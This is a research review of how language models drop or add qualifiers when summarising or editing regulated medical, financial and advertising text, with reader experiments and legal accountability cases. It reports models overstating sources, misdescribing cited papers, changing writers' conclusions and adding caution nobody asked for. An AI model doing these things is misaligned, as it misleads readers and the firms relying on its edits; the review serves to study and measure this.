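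The results in the right-hand column suggest that adding a sentence to the prompt may not fix the problem. Adding "do not introduce any inaccuracies" roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, except with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Telling the models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference.

Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, did help. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Programmers can usually change this setting, but people using a chat window mostly can't.

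The scoring is stricter than advertising law in some ways and looser in others. Changing "bariatric surgery was associated with" less cancer to "is associated with" counted as an overgeneralisation, though few regulators would object to that. But a summary that dropped the dose could pass if it stayed in the past tense. Developers have now released successors to all ten models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested, the newest of which they tested in March 2025. Among those ten, newer models tended to do worse, but the trend was uneven and is weak evidence about the models firms use now.

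### Edits that were meant to be small

Language models can change a text's claims even when correcting grammar, which, unlike summarizing, doesn't require leaving anything out. As the first section described, Claude Haiku dropped a "perhaps" and reversed a comparison when asked to edit only the grammar of a student's essay on self-driving cars. The reversed comparison contradicted the paragraph's conclusion that America was not ready for the cars. Haiku also added a condition the student had not written, that the country should wait until it could introduce them "efficiently".

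The example comes from an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues on 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. An expert commented on each draft, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with one of five instructions: improve the essay, make only the necessary corrections, fix the grammar, complete it, or expand it.

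The students made small revisions that went in different directions, while all three models changed the essays more and made nearly every one more formal and more favourable to the cars. The models made the largest changes when they had to complete or expand an essay, but their minimal and grammar edits also changed the text more than the researchers thought acceptable. When told to make only necessary corrections, the models still used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns.

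The loss of pronouns could matter in company reports, because a model that tends to remove the first person would also tend to remove the "we believe" that mattered in *Omnicare*.

There are two problems with treating this as a test of grammar correction. The models received the expert's comments along with the instruction, and some of those comments were about content, so they may have prompted changes beyond grammar. They probably aren't the main cause, because the emotional tone of the essays changed even more without them. The bigger problem is that Abdulhai and colleagues report that models frequently changed a writer's conclusion but print only a few examples, so a compliance officer can't tell whether a grammar edit reverses a claim in one text out of five or one out of five hundred.

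### Why distance is not materiality

Abdulhai and colleagues mostly measured how much each text changed between draft and revision. They converted both versions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content, and measured the distance between the two lists. They also compared how often each word appeared, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 1 if they have no words in common.

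A lawyer can't rely on that formula, as pair (c) shows. The original was "We believe our practices comply with privacy law, though regulators may disagree." Deleting "We believe" gives a score of about 0.09, while the plain-English version suggested earlier, "We think we comply with privacy law, but regulators may disagree", scores about 0.27. The formula therefore rates the harmless rewording as three times as far from the original as the edit that removes the marker of opinion. Embeddings would probably do somewhat better, but both edited sentences are still about privacy compliance, and a two-word difference in a long report would barely change the score.

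Materiality also depends on the reader, whom a comparison of two texts leaves out. Dropping "if you make no withdrawals" from an offer of 4% interest matters a great deal to a saver who expects to need the money, but not at all to one who doesn't. A regulator asks whether the change is likely to affect what people decide.

Measures of faithfulness have a related weakness, because they depend on a judgment about which details are important. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses an AI model to judge whether summaries represent a document's main claim, and its scoring guide allows summaries to leave out the methodology. That is reasonable for a news summary, but in pair (a) the methodology, a 12-week trial of 60 adults, was most of what limited the claim.

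### Claims compiled from many documents

In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied AI systems that search for documents and write reports with citations. They asked what would have to change in a claim to make it faithful to its evidence, a question closer to the legal one. They use "claim smoothing" to mean drawing a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the documents as a whole justify.

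Their scoring works in five steps:

1. A model picks out the main conclusions of a report, word for word, along with any hedges.
2. Two AI agents read every document the report cites. One looks for evidence that supports the conclusion, and the other looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it.
3. A model lists the separate issues that bear on the conclusion, such as cost or performance.
4. It sorts the evidence by issue, so that findings on the same point are side by side.
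5. GPT-5 gives the conclusion a score from 1 to 5, according to the smallest repair it needs.

A claim that scores 1 can stay as it is, and one that scores 2 needs an added caveat. At 3, the claim itself must change, for example in scope or certainty, and a reader would draw a materially different conclusion from the corrected version. This is close to this report's definition of a meaning-altering edit. A claim that scores 4 needs substantial narrowing or a mixed verdict, and one that scores 5 needs replacing.

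The researchers tested seven systems on 125 questions from four collections. These are the results for the largest collection, which has 65 questions about AI research.

| System | Average score | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 1.93 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 1.95 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 2.36 | 51% | 4% |
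| QUEST (open model) | 2.50 | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 2.52 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open model) | 2.57 | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% | 35% |

The differences between systems are probably smaller than they look here. Two of the researchers scored 73 claims without knowing which system had written them. The first ranked the three systems in that sample in the same order as GPT-5 did, but put Gemini only 0.75 points above Luna, compared with 1.33 points in GPT-5's scores. The same researcher gave 3 or more to 62% of the claims that GPT-5 scored 3 or more. The two researchers gave the same score to 58% of the claims. Even with a generous allowance for these disagreements, a large share of the systems' conclusions went further than their sources.

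Much of the smoothing removed qualifiers in familiar ways. Some claims generalized a result from one setting, and others added final-sounding phrases such as "definitively proves". The system also combined several findings, each sound by itself, into a conclusion that nobody had tested, which does not happen in any of the four invented pairs. In advertising, this would be like citing one trial of vitamin C and another of collagen to claim that a product containing both works better than either.

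The wording of the question also seemed to matter. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more smoothing when the question was which of two approaches was more promising, because the system had to pick a winner and then dropped whatever counted against it. A marketing brief to explain why a product is better than its rival also presupposes a winner.

They also tested a remedy. The systems had mostly worked from short search extracts. Luna had opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 only 2%. The researchers therefore gave these two systems the full documents, instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or both.

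| Claims scoring 3 or more | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions | 26% | 44% |
| With full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

For Luna, neither change did much on its own, but together they more than halved the problem in both systems. A firm that wants a model to write a claim should presumably give it the whole trial report and explain what the claim has to preserve. The firm would still have to check the result, since between an eighth and a quarter of the conclusions needed more than an added caveat.

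### Caution nobody asked for

Models can also make a clear statement vaguer. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six recent systems whether anyone had already studied a given research question. He took 40 questions from newly accepted conference papers that came out after the models' training, and excluded those papers from the search results, so the right answer was that the question was still open.

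When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly classified 98% of the questions as unstudied, but its ordinary answers made this clear for only 8%. They usually described the question as open but presented earlier work as having covered most of it. The other five systems had the same fault, with gaps of 30 to 62 percentage points between their yes-or-no and ordinary answers. When somebody had already studied a question and the model had the relevant paper, 88–100% of ordinary answers made that clear.

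These answers were too cautious about the verdict and not cautious enough about the evidence. On the same 40 questions, three of the systems said 43 times that a cited paper nearly answered the question, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. When Zyskind had the systems check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34. A model can evidently misdescribe a source in one reply even though it assesses the same source correctly in another.

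A fixed format made most of the answers clear. Zyskind put the model's own yes-or-no verdict and its separate checks of the papers into a template, with the verdict first, followed by an explanation of what the closest paper left unanswered. Astra's rate of clear answers rose from 8% to 95%. In a version of the test where all six systems had the same papers, the average rose from 52% to 92%. Asking the model to begin with its verdict raised the rate only to 63%, because the rest of the answer made the verdict less clear.

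This is encouraging for texts with compulsory wording. A firm could have ordinary software insert the FCA's crypto warning word for word, so that no model rephrases it. But the weaker result for verdict-first answers suggests that a model writing the surrounding copy could still undermine a correct warning. A template also repeats any mistakes in the verdict. With the shared papers, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly classified 15% of the open questions as studied, and its rebuilt answers were wrong or unclear at the same rate.

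The evidence is narrow, since AI models did the labelling and most of the questions concern machine learning. But *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a task much closer to copy-editing. It prints paragraphs from research papers alongside rewrites by GPT-6 Astra. In one rewrite, the model deleted a figure of 30–50% and added four statements about what the research had not shown. In another, it dropped the authors' claim to have the best results in their field and limited their comparison to the settings they had tested. The older GPT-5.5 added only a short phrase about scope when given one of the same paragraphs.

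Some of this caution was justified. Astra withdrew the authors' explanation of one result, and a check against the full paper supported doing so. But in regulated texts, an added qualifier can be as wrong as a missing one, as in the earlier examples of the reworded data breach and the Photofrin video.

### What models learn about drug risks

A model that writes about a drug from memory may never have learned the qualifier. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) chose three indications and three contraindications for each of 574 drugs from a medical database. They searched the drug's Wikipedia article and up to 40 research abstracts for each condition, and found 29% of the indications but only 16% of the contraindications.

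FDA labels did not have this imbalance. For the 472 drugs with a label, the labels named 24% of the database's indications and 23% of its contraindications. Both figures are low partly because the database often lists a specific form of a disease when the label names only the general condition.

Small language models had the same gap as the prose. The researchers gave five versions of the Qwen2.5 model multiple-choice questions with five options, so guessing would score 20%. Accuracy on what drugs treat rose from 32% for the smallest version to 50% for the largest, but accuracy on who should avoid them stayed between 22% and 27% at every size.

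Giving models the label helped when it contained the answer. On 135 questions about contraindications listed in the label, three small models, including a version of Qwen2.5, averaged 40% with a passage from Wikipedia or research abstracts and 56% with a passage from the label. When the label didn't list the condition, accuracy fell by about five points. The section headed "Contraindications" listed under 3% of the database's contraindications, while the whole label listed 23%. Many of the rest are warnings to take care, which the database counts as contraindications although they don't forbid the drug outright. A company that gives a model only that section leaves out most of the label's safety information.

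These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may well recall contraindications better. Multiple-choice questions also test recall, whereas pair (d) was a rewriting task with the kidney warning in the text. Gaps in recall can't easily explain why a model would delete that warning. In the same study, passages that stated the answer improved accuracy on contraindications at least as much as on indications.

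### Causes, tested and conjectured

There is fairly good evidence that several conditions matter, because the experiments changed them directly. Lower temperature reduced overgeneralisation in the older models. Giving models full documents together with detailed instructions reduced smoothing. Zyskind also tested what made models hedge their verdicts. Replacing the most similar earlier paper with one that shared only the topic cut the share of hedged answers from 61% to 33%, although the question was just as open.

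Ignorance is also an unlikely cause, at least in that task, because the systems gave the right verdict when he asked for it directly. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged the questions more accurately but had larger gaps between their verdicts and their answers, so buying a better model may not fix the wording.

The most common explanation for overclaiming is that developers train models on human ratings. People compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If raters like confident, general answers, a model will learn to write "reduces stiffness" rather than "reduced stiffness in a 12-week trial of 60 adults". Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this, and cite earlier research in which such training made models hedge less. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that optimising for approval makes writing more persuasive in general, which would explain why their models added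 both emotional language and statistical arguments. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* also attributes undisclosed departures from a source to alignment training, the stage meant to make models helpful and safe.

The theory is plausible, but neither Peters and Chin-Yee nor Abdulhai and colleagues compared the same model with and without this training. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, overgeneralised less than most of the other new models, as they would expect of a model still in development, but one model is very weak evidence. The theory also has to explain why GPT-6 Astra, which went through modern training, adds many qualifiers. Developers may now reward caution, or raters' preferences may never have been the main cause.

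Other explanations are more speculative. Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether telling a model to avoid inaccuracies makes inaccuracies more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. They also suggest that fine-tuning may overwrite earlier skills, and that models may have learned overgeneralisation from scientists' own papers. Rayeed and colleagues think that models learn little about contraindications because their training text seldom mentions them, but the companies haven't released that text, so the researchers have only a correlation.

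The request itself is an obvious possible cause of overclaiming, but these experiments mostly don't test it. Peters and Chin-Yee asked for plain summaries and didn't tell any model to write as a marketer, which they think could change the results. A prompt for punchier copy encourages a model to remove qualifiers, so it might well produce more overclaiming than anything they measured.

### Whether people do better

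The best comparison with human writers comes from the 100 medical articles, which experts had already summarized for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The human summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a broad conclusion. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

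People often report an odds ratio like this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference when the outcome is common. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of human summaries had a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean about 55% of the models' summaries did, which is still nearly three times the human rate. The comparison included no Claude models, though Claude's summaries of abstracts had stayed closest to the originals.

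The human writers in these studies had advantages that a copywriter lacks. The *Journal Watch* writers were experts with nothing to sell, and the students in the essay experiment were revising their own arguments, so they knew what they meant. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press officers and marketers have stronger reasons to exaggerate.

Another approach compares writing published before and after language models became widely available. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) examined the abstracts of 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025. Hedges such as "may", "might", "suggest" and "likely" fell 22.8%, from 1.88 per thousand words in papers from before ChatGPT to 1.45 in later ones. The average abstract has 177 words, so this is a drop from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. Assertive words such as "prove" and "outperform"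 stayed almost level.

Jang and colleagues argue that a change in research culture would also have increased assertive words, so the pattern fits models removing caution. I expect this to persuade few sceptics, since researchers can hedge less without using more assertive words. The study also doesn't identify which abstracts involved AI. It cites an estimate that models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share applied here and every other abstract kept its hedges, models would have had to delete every hedge in the abstracts they modified to cause the whole decline. Either machine-learning researchers used AI much more than that, or something else was also reducing hedges.

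Copywriters also dropped qualifiers before ChatGPT was available. GlaxoSmithKline's four unlawful rewordings for Ribena date from 2014 at the latest. A fair comparison would give the same approved claims to copywriters and to current models, ask both for a shorter version, and have compliance staff judge the results without knowing who wrote them. None of the studies in this section made that comparison.

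## Experiments on how readers take qualified and unqualified claims

In experiments, dropping a qualifier tends to change what readers think a text claims, though the measured change is often small. Clearer risk warnings have larger effects, but many people never notice a warning. Simplifying text, including with AI, can also improve understanding. In most of these studies, the researchers wrote the competing versions themselves, so the results show how wording affects readers but not how models typically change it.

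### "Reduces", "reduced" and "might reduce"

The edited line in pair (a), "These capsules reduce joint stiffness", is a generic, meaning a claim with no number or quantity attached. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) compared generics with two more careful wordings. They wrote each of 18 conclusions from psychology and medical journals in three ways: as a generic, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"; in the past tense; and hedged with "might" or "the study suggests that".

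The participants were 192 laypeople with at most a bachelor's degree and 240 people with higher degrees, mainly psychologists and biomedical researchers. Each person saw only one version of any conclusion. They rated from 1 to 5 how widely the conclusion applied (from "only to the people studied" to "all people"), how credible it was, and how likely they were to share or use it. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

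On how widely a conclusion applied, the past tense scored 0.36 points lower than the generic and the hedged version 0.30 lower. Those averages include the experts, who reacted more strongly to the wording. The published coefficients imply that laypeople marked down both careful versions by only about a quarter of a point. The groups also disagreed about the generics themselves:

| Ratings of generics, compared with laypeople's | How widely it applies | Credibility |
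|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A scientist who approves "reduces joint stiffness" may therefore interpret it more narrowly than the customers who read it. Asking a chatbot how customers will interpret the sentence probably won't help, since both models rated generic claims as broader and more credible than laypeople did. The models also barely distinguished generic claims from past-tense ones.

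Hedged conclusions scored 0.14 points lower on credibility than generics, while past-tense ones scored slightly higher. At the end, participants chose the best way to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Most humans (64%) picked "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% picked the generic, which ChatGPT-5 picked 52% of the time. People particularly disliked "might", which some thought too guarded to tell them anything. A copywriter who thinks "may" sounds weak therefore has a point, but attributing the claim to the study seems better than deleting the hedge.

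Participants read single sentences, with no product on sale. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that some may have rated how broad a sentence sounded rather than how broadly they believed the finding applied. The experiment also didn't test trial details such as "12-week" or "60 adults".

### Phrases and side effects in drug advertisements

FDA researchers have studied the wording of drug promotion. Betts, Sullivan and colleagues (2023), in *An Assessment of Terms and Phrases Commonly Used in Prescription Drug Promotion*, surveyed 1,069 American consumers and 1,080 primary care physicians. One question gave several descriptions of an asthma drug and asked how likely a patient taking it was to have a severe attack, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Consumers averaged 2.78 when the drug was "shown to prevent" attacks and 3.07 when it was "shown to help prevent" them. Physicians averaged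 2.41 and 2.72.

Dropping "help" therefore made both groups more optimistic by about 0.3 points. The difference is modest, and respondents who rate similar phrases one after another may look harder for differences than they would in a real advertisement. Physicians expected fewer attacks than consumers did whichever phrase they read. They may know more about treated asthma, but the result gives little support to the assumption that doctors will discount promotional wording. "Proven effective" implied a guarantee of success to 42% of consumers and 36% of physicians.

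Vague quantities were also risky. Betts and colleagues asked consumers how many people out of 100 each vague term brought to mind. The answers averaged 26 for "some", 59 for "many" and 79 for "most", but varied widely for each term. If a model changed "30% of patients" to "many patients", the average reader would picture about twice the real number.

The FDA's *Completed Research Projects* summarises several experiments on where to put risk information. Four tested very short online advertisements, some of which named a serious risk while others only linked to the risks. Few people clicked the link on first viewing, and people were more likely to recognise the risk later if the advertisement had named it. However, when researchers told people to pay attention to the advertisement, those who had already seen one serious risk were sometimes less likely to click the link for the rest. In two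 other studies, disclosures about what a cancer trial had measured helped people avoid misreading the results, which is relevant to claims like the "response" in the Niktimvo promotion.

More risk information isn't always better, though. In an FDA experiment on print advertisements, people spent longer on those with either a long safety section or a separate summary of risks, and sometimes remembered more risks, but having both made no further difference. RAPS's *FDA to study drug risk information in DTC print ad* mentions a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which people perceived a drug as riskier when the advertisement gave only limited information. A model that trims minor side effects could therefore make a serious one more prominent. This doesn't justify the rewrite in pair (d), where the model cut the serious side effect.

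### What investors learn from a warning

The FCA's *Research Notes* summarises three experiments behind the regulator's 2022 proposals on high-risk investments, and reports that the warning "Your capital is at risk" is often "white noise" to investors. *Going beyond 'capital at risk'* (Delias, Farghly and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment on warnings, which analysed responses from 14,250 people who browsed two mock investment pages. The first page always offered stocks with the standard warning. The second offered either crowdfunding or cryptoassets, with a randomly chosen warning.

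Some people saw the standard warning in small print, and others saw the same words larger on a red background. The rest saw one of several new warnings, which were also large and red. All of these stated that investors could lose everything they put in and probably wouldn't be protected if things went wrong, and linked to a two-minute explanation. The new warnings had these effects, compared with the small print:

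- The chance of answering a comprehension question correctly rose by 6 to 10 percentage points.
- The share who rated cryptoassets at least 8 out of 10 for risk rose from 71% by 13 to 17 points.
- The share who would advise a friend saving for a house to put money into cryptoassets fell by 7 to 10 points.
- The average amount they suggested for cryptoassets fell from £1,608 by between £423 and £522.

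For cryptoassets, putting the old wording in larger, redder type had no measurable effect, so the improvement came from the new content. Some of it probably came from the linked explanation, which contained the answers to three of the six questions. Even after the most effective warnings, more than 60% of participants still recommended the high-risk investment, though they were advising an imaginary friend about imaginary money.

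Clearer warnings on the crowdfunding page also made stocks, shown on the other page, seem less risky. In the crowdfunding group, 59% of people who saw only standard warnings rated stocks at least 6 out of 10 for risk, compared with as few as 46% of those who saw a new warning on the crowdfunding page. Delias and colleagues suspect that showing only two products exaggerated the contrast. If they're wrong, a model that makes one product's warning clearer could make the product beside it look safer, even if the second product's text stays the same.

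About a third of those who saw only small-print warnings reported seeing no warning on either page. Deleting "Your capital is at risk" would presumably change nothing for them. But no group saw a high-risk investment without a warning, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of an edit like the one in pair (b), which deleted a warning.

The industry has tested friendlier wording for mainstream investments. The Wisdom Council (2026), a research firm working for the Investment Association, surveyed 1,010 British savers and investors in late 2025. Everyone answered questions about the standard text, "Capital at risk. Past performance does not guarantee future returns", and then about one of three alternatives:

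- **A** stated that "historically", money invested for over five years grows more than cash savings, but that investments can also fall and people "might not" get everything back.
- **B** presented investing for five to ten years or more as a way to build long-term savings, with a reminder that investments can fall and people might not get everything back.
- **C** read, "Remember, growth is not guaranteed. Investments can fall as well as rise."

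The table gives the share of people who chose each message as one of the main points.

| Message | Standard | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing is risky | 59% | 31% | 41% | 49% |
| I may lose everything | 38% | 21% | 23% | 25% |
| Investing is better than cash | 9% | 26% | 7% | 6% |
| I can't access my money for at least five years | 0% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| My investment matures at five years | 0% | 11% | 10% | 0% |

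If fewer people fear losing everything in an ordinary diversified fund, their understanding is probably more accurate. The five-year figures reflect clear misunderstandings, and nearly a fifth of people who read A or B came away with one. The comparison is rough because people could choose only three messages, so their choices are spread more thinly across a text that makes more points. It also measures what people took away from the texts, and most of those messages have no right answer.

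The Wisdom Council advises firms to be specific because "vague or conditional language undermines trust", and gives "historically" and "might" as examples, though only a handful of people had complained about those words. A copywriter who followed the advice literally would turn A into a promise that money invested for over five years grows more than cash, which isn't always true. An earlier draft from the discussion groups said that investments "usually" achieve higher returns, but "usually" had already been cut from A.

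More balanced risk warnings can also lead people to invest more. In an experiment in TISA's *Risk Warnings Summary Report* (2024), women invested 21% more and men 7% more when the warning included long-run returns. TISA represents savings and investment firms, which would welcome that result, but investing more may still be good for savers who keep too much in cash.

### When simpler text improves understanding

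The largest test of AI simplification is Google's *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025). It randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original or simplified passages on subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance, and some saw both versions. Readers of the original text answered 44.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, and readers of the simplified text answered 48.2% correctly. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical papers and 5.5 for finance. There was still a gain when people couldn't look back at the text.

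This randomised study, whose questions were written before anyone had seen the simplified passages, is strong evidence that simplification can help. But Google had tuned its instructions over 824 rounds, using automatic checks that penalised lost or distorted information, so the result may not apply to a marketer who simply types "make this simpler" into a chatbot.

Even the tuned system altered claims. The biggest improvement, 38 points on one question, came on a passage about a lung disease that the original described as "increasingly recognized". The system changed this to "a lung condition that's becoming more common", but doctors may recognise a disease more often without more people having it. The question asked what happens to patients' lungs, so readers could answer it correctly and still come away with a false belief about whether the disease is becoming more common.

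Readers also became more confident, including in subjects where their accuracy hardly improved. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension. Simplification lowered scores on some questions, and the researchers couldn't tell whether chance or distortion was the cause.

In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 laypeople read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews and then three personalised ones, which a model wrote after each person had questioned a chatbot about the research. People understood the personalised summaries better, but the wording may not fully explain this, because they always read those summaries second and had already asked about the topic. Personalisation also increased the risk of invented content and of reinforcing what a reader already believed. An earlier study cited in the paper, by Guo and colleagues (2025),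 found that people understood ordinary AI summaries less well than human ones, even though they rated the two similarly.

The medical experts who chose the questions for *RELAY* left out methodological details because they considered them less important to laypeople, so the test couldn't show whether a simplified text had dropped a trial's length or size. Preference tests are even less informative about such omissions. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers favoured the AI version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments, yet replacing technical terms with generic ones could make the text less precise. A simplified text that has lost a qualifier can still beat the original in all these tests if no question covers it.

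### How firms test comprehension

Financial firms in Britain are supposed to know whether customers understand their communications. The FCA's *Consumer understanding* (March 2026) reviews how they check this, drawing on a September 2025 survey of 38 firms, supervisory work and consumer research. The better firms ran short comprehension surveys, compared versions of a risk warning, or asked customers to explain a promotion in their own words. One tested new communications on customers in vulnerable circumstances and redrafted them until those customers correctly recalled at least 80% of the key points. A smaller firm phoned three to five customers every fortnight and asked them to read back the key elements of their product.

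Some other firms claimed to have tested their communications but gave little evidence of it, and several treated sales figures or a lack of complaints as proof of understanding. Customers who don't know that a limit exists are unlikely to complain that it wasn't mentioned, at least until they lose money. For financial promotions, many firms relied only on compliance checks or sales data. The FCA also criticised firms that shortened wording without making the key information clearer. The FCA doesn't say how many firms had each failing, and 38 firms would be too few to estimate an industry-wide rate reliably.

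The 80% target is reasonable, but the questions need to come from the approved version. If a firm writes them from an AI-edited text that no longer mentions withdrawal conditions, customers could recall every key point and still not know that a withdrawal costs them their interest.

### Who thinks AI financial information is regulated

People who trust AI may check its wording less. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports an online survey of 24 July 2026 of 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. Of these, 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio, 46% for the press and 29% for social media influencers. The survey also found that 44% wrongly believed AI-generated financial information is regulated, 32% mistakenly expected compensation if AI advice went wrong, and 38% thought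 it was fine to base an investment decision solely on AI output.

Of the same people, 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information and 86% understood the need to check its sources, but the survey didn't directly measure whether they checked them.

The announcement only paraphrases the questions, which matters most for the 44%. General-purpose chatbots are unregulated, but the FCA notes that a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. A promotion that an authorised firm drafts with AI is regulated like any other. A respondent thinking of either case could reasonably have answered "regulated".

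Abdi (2026), in *Millions turn to AI for financial advice despite FCA warnings*, soon repeated the figure as 44% of "consumers" holding the mistaken belief, without mentioning the respondents' age range or their interest in investing. Older people and those with no plans to invest might well answer differently.

### From a change in belief to a material change

Researchers can test whether a qualifier matters to readers by randomly assigning people to read the text with or without it, keeping everything else the same. For pair (d), they could recruit people with diabetes, ask them who must not take the drug, and then ask whether they would request it from their doctor. The first answer measures belief and the second an intended choice. None of the studies here ran that test on any of the four pairs.

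Such tests are expensive if a firm wants to detect small effects. Delias and colleagues calculated that they needed 750 people per version to detect differences of around six or seven percentage points. A firm with 40 AI-written variants would need 30,000 people to test them all to that standard.

A court would still have to decide whether the change was material. The FTC presumes that health claims are material without requiring a survey, so an advertiser couldn't rely on a small measured effect as a defense. In securities cases the standard is the reasonable investor, who may be more attentive than the people in an experiment. Even if a third of readers overlook a warning, the risk of loss can still be important to a reasonable investor. A difference of 0.3 points on a five-point scale can be statistically significant without establishing a legal threshold. A result for one sentence could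 also change if the sentence appeared beside a chart, a price or a prominent warning.

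## Who is accountable for a dropped qualifier

The firm that publishes a regulated communication is nearly always responsible for its wording, even if software removed the qualifier. Approvers, managers and advertising agencies can be liable too, but mostly only if they were careless or dishonest. The law is less settled when an advertising platform, search engine or email app shortens the text. The company that shortened it may have no duty to keep the qualifier, and the firm may never see the shortened version.

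### The firm that publishes

A firm can't blame the software for a dropped qualifier. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI for the FCA's board, cites the Law Commission's position that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute one. It concludes that financial firms remain responsible for their services when they use another company's model, even for behaviour they can't directly control. The FTC and the FDA don't have to prove intent or carelessness, so buying the tool from a reputable vendor is no defence, though it might make a regulator more lenient.

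The best-known ruling on the subject involves Air Canada. After a death in the family in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight on the airline's website, where a chatbot told him that people who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the actual policy, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt paid full fare and applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused it.

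In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Rivers also found that the chatbot's link to the correct policy didn't excuse the airline, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

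*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is weak authority. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it to other legal scholars as a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. Air Canada also defended itself badly, giving the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and relying on contract terms it did not produce. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treats the ruling as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools, which seems about right.

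Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore have won, although an advertiser with the same test records could still lose an FTC case.

The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter of 2 April to a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs that had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records. Inspectors found that the firm had never validated its manufacturing process, which the law requires it to do. The owner replied that she hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent never told her.

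The FDA objected that nobody had checked the documents, not to the use of AI itself. The missing check broke a rule on the duties of a drug maker's quality unit. If Purolea resumes production, an authorised person from that unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports an attorney's view that the letter doesn't mean the agency opposes AI.

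The Purolea letter is a poor guide to how the FDA would treat AI-written promotion, because its AI passage concerns manufacturing and the firm had much more basic problems, including insects and filth in the building and no tests for microbes. The FDA also objected to the names on two labels, "Shingles Relief" and "Ultra Genital Herpes Relief", but didn't connect them to AI. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts this as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. Still, "the AI didn't tell me" probably won't excuse a marketing department that omits a contraindication either.

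### The people who sign off

In Britain, an authorised firm that approves somebody else's financial promotion must check that the content meets the FCA's rules. If the firm breaks those rules, a private investor who loses money as a result can often sue it. In May 2026, the FCA published a review of ten such firms, based on samples of promotions they had approved. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA review of financial promotion approvers* (2026) reports that some approved unsubstantiated claims, and that others relied on third-party templates instead of doing proper checks. As a result, one firm had to carry out a remediation exercise and some websites had to block retail customers, according to the FCA's *Review of financial promotion approvers finds some firms need to raise standards*.

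A sample of ten firms is too small to show how common poor approval is. But an approver who relies on a program's output to treat a promotion as compliant is doing much the same as one who relies on a template, and could face the same criticism.

Inside authorised firms, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named people responsible for particular parts of the business. If the firm breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the FCA can act against that manager personally, but it has to show that they didn't take the steps a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take. A head of marketing would have a good defence if they had banned unapproved AI edits, trained staff and checked samples, but not if they had given everybody a rewriting tool without such safeguards.

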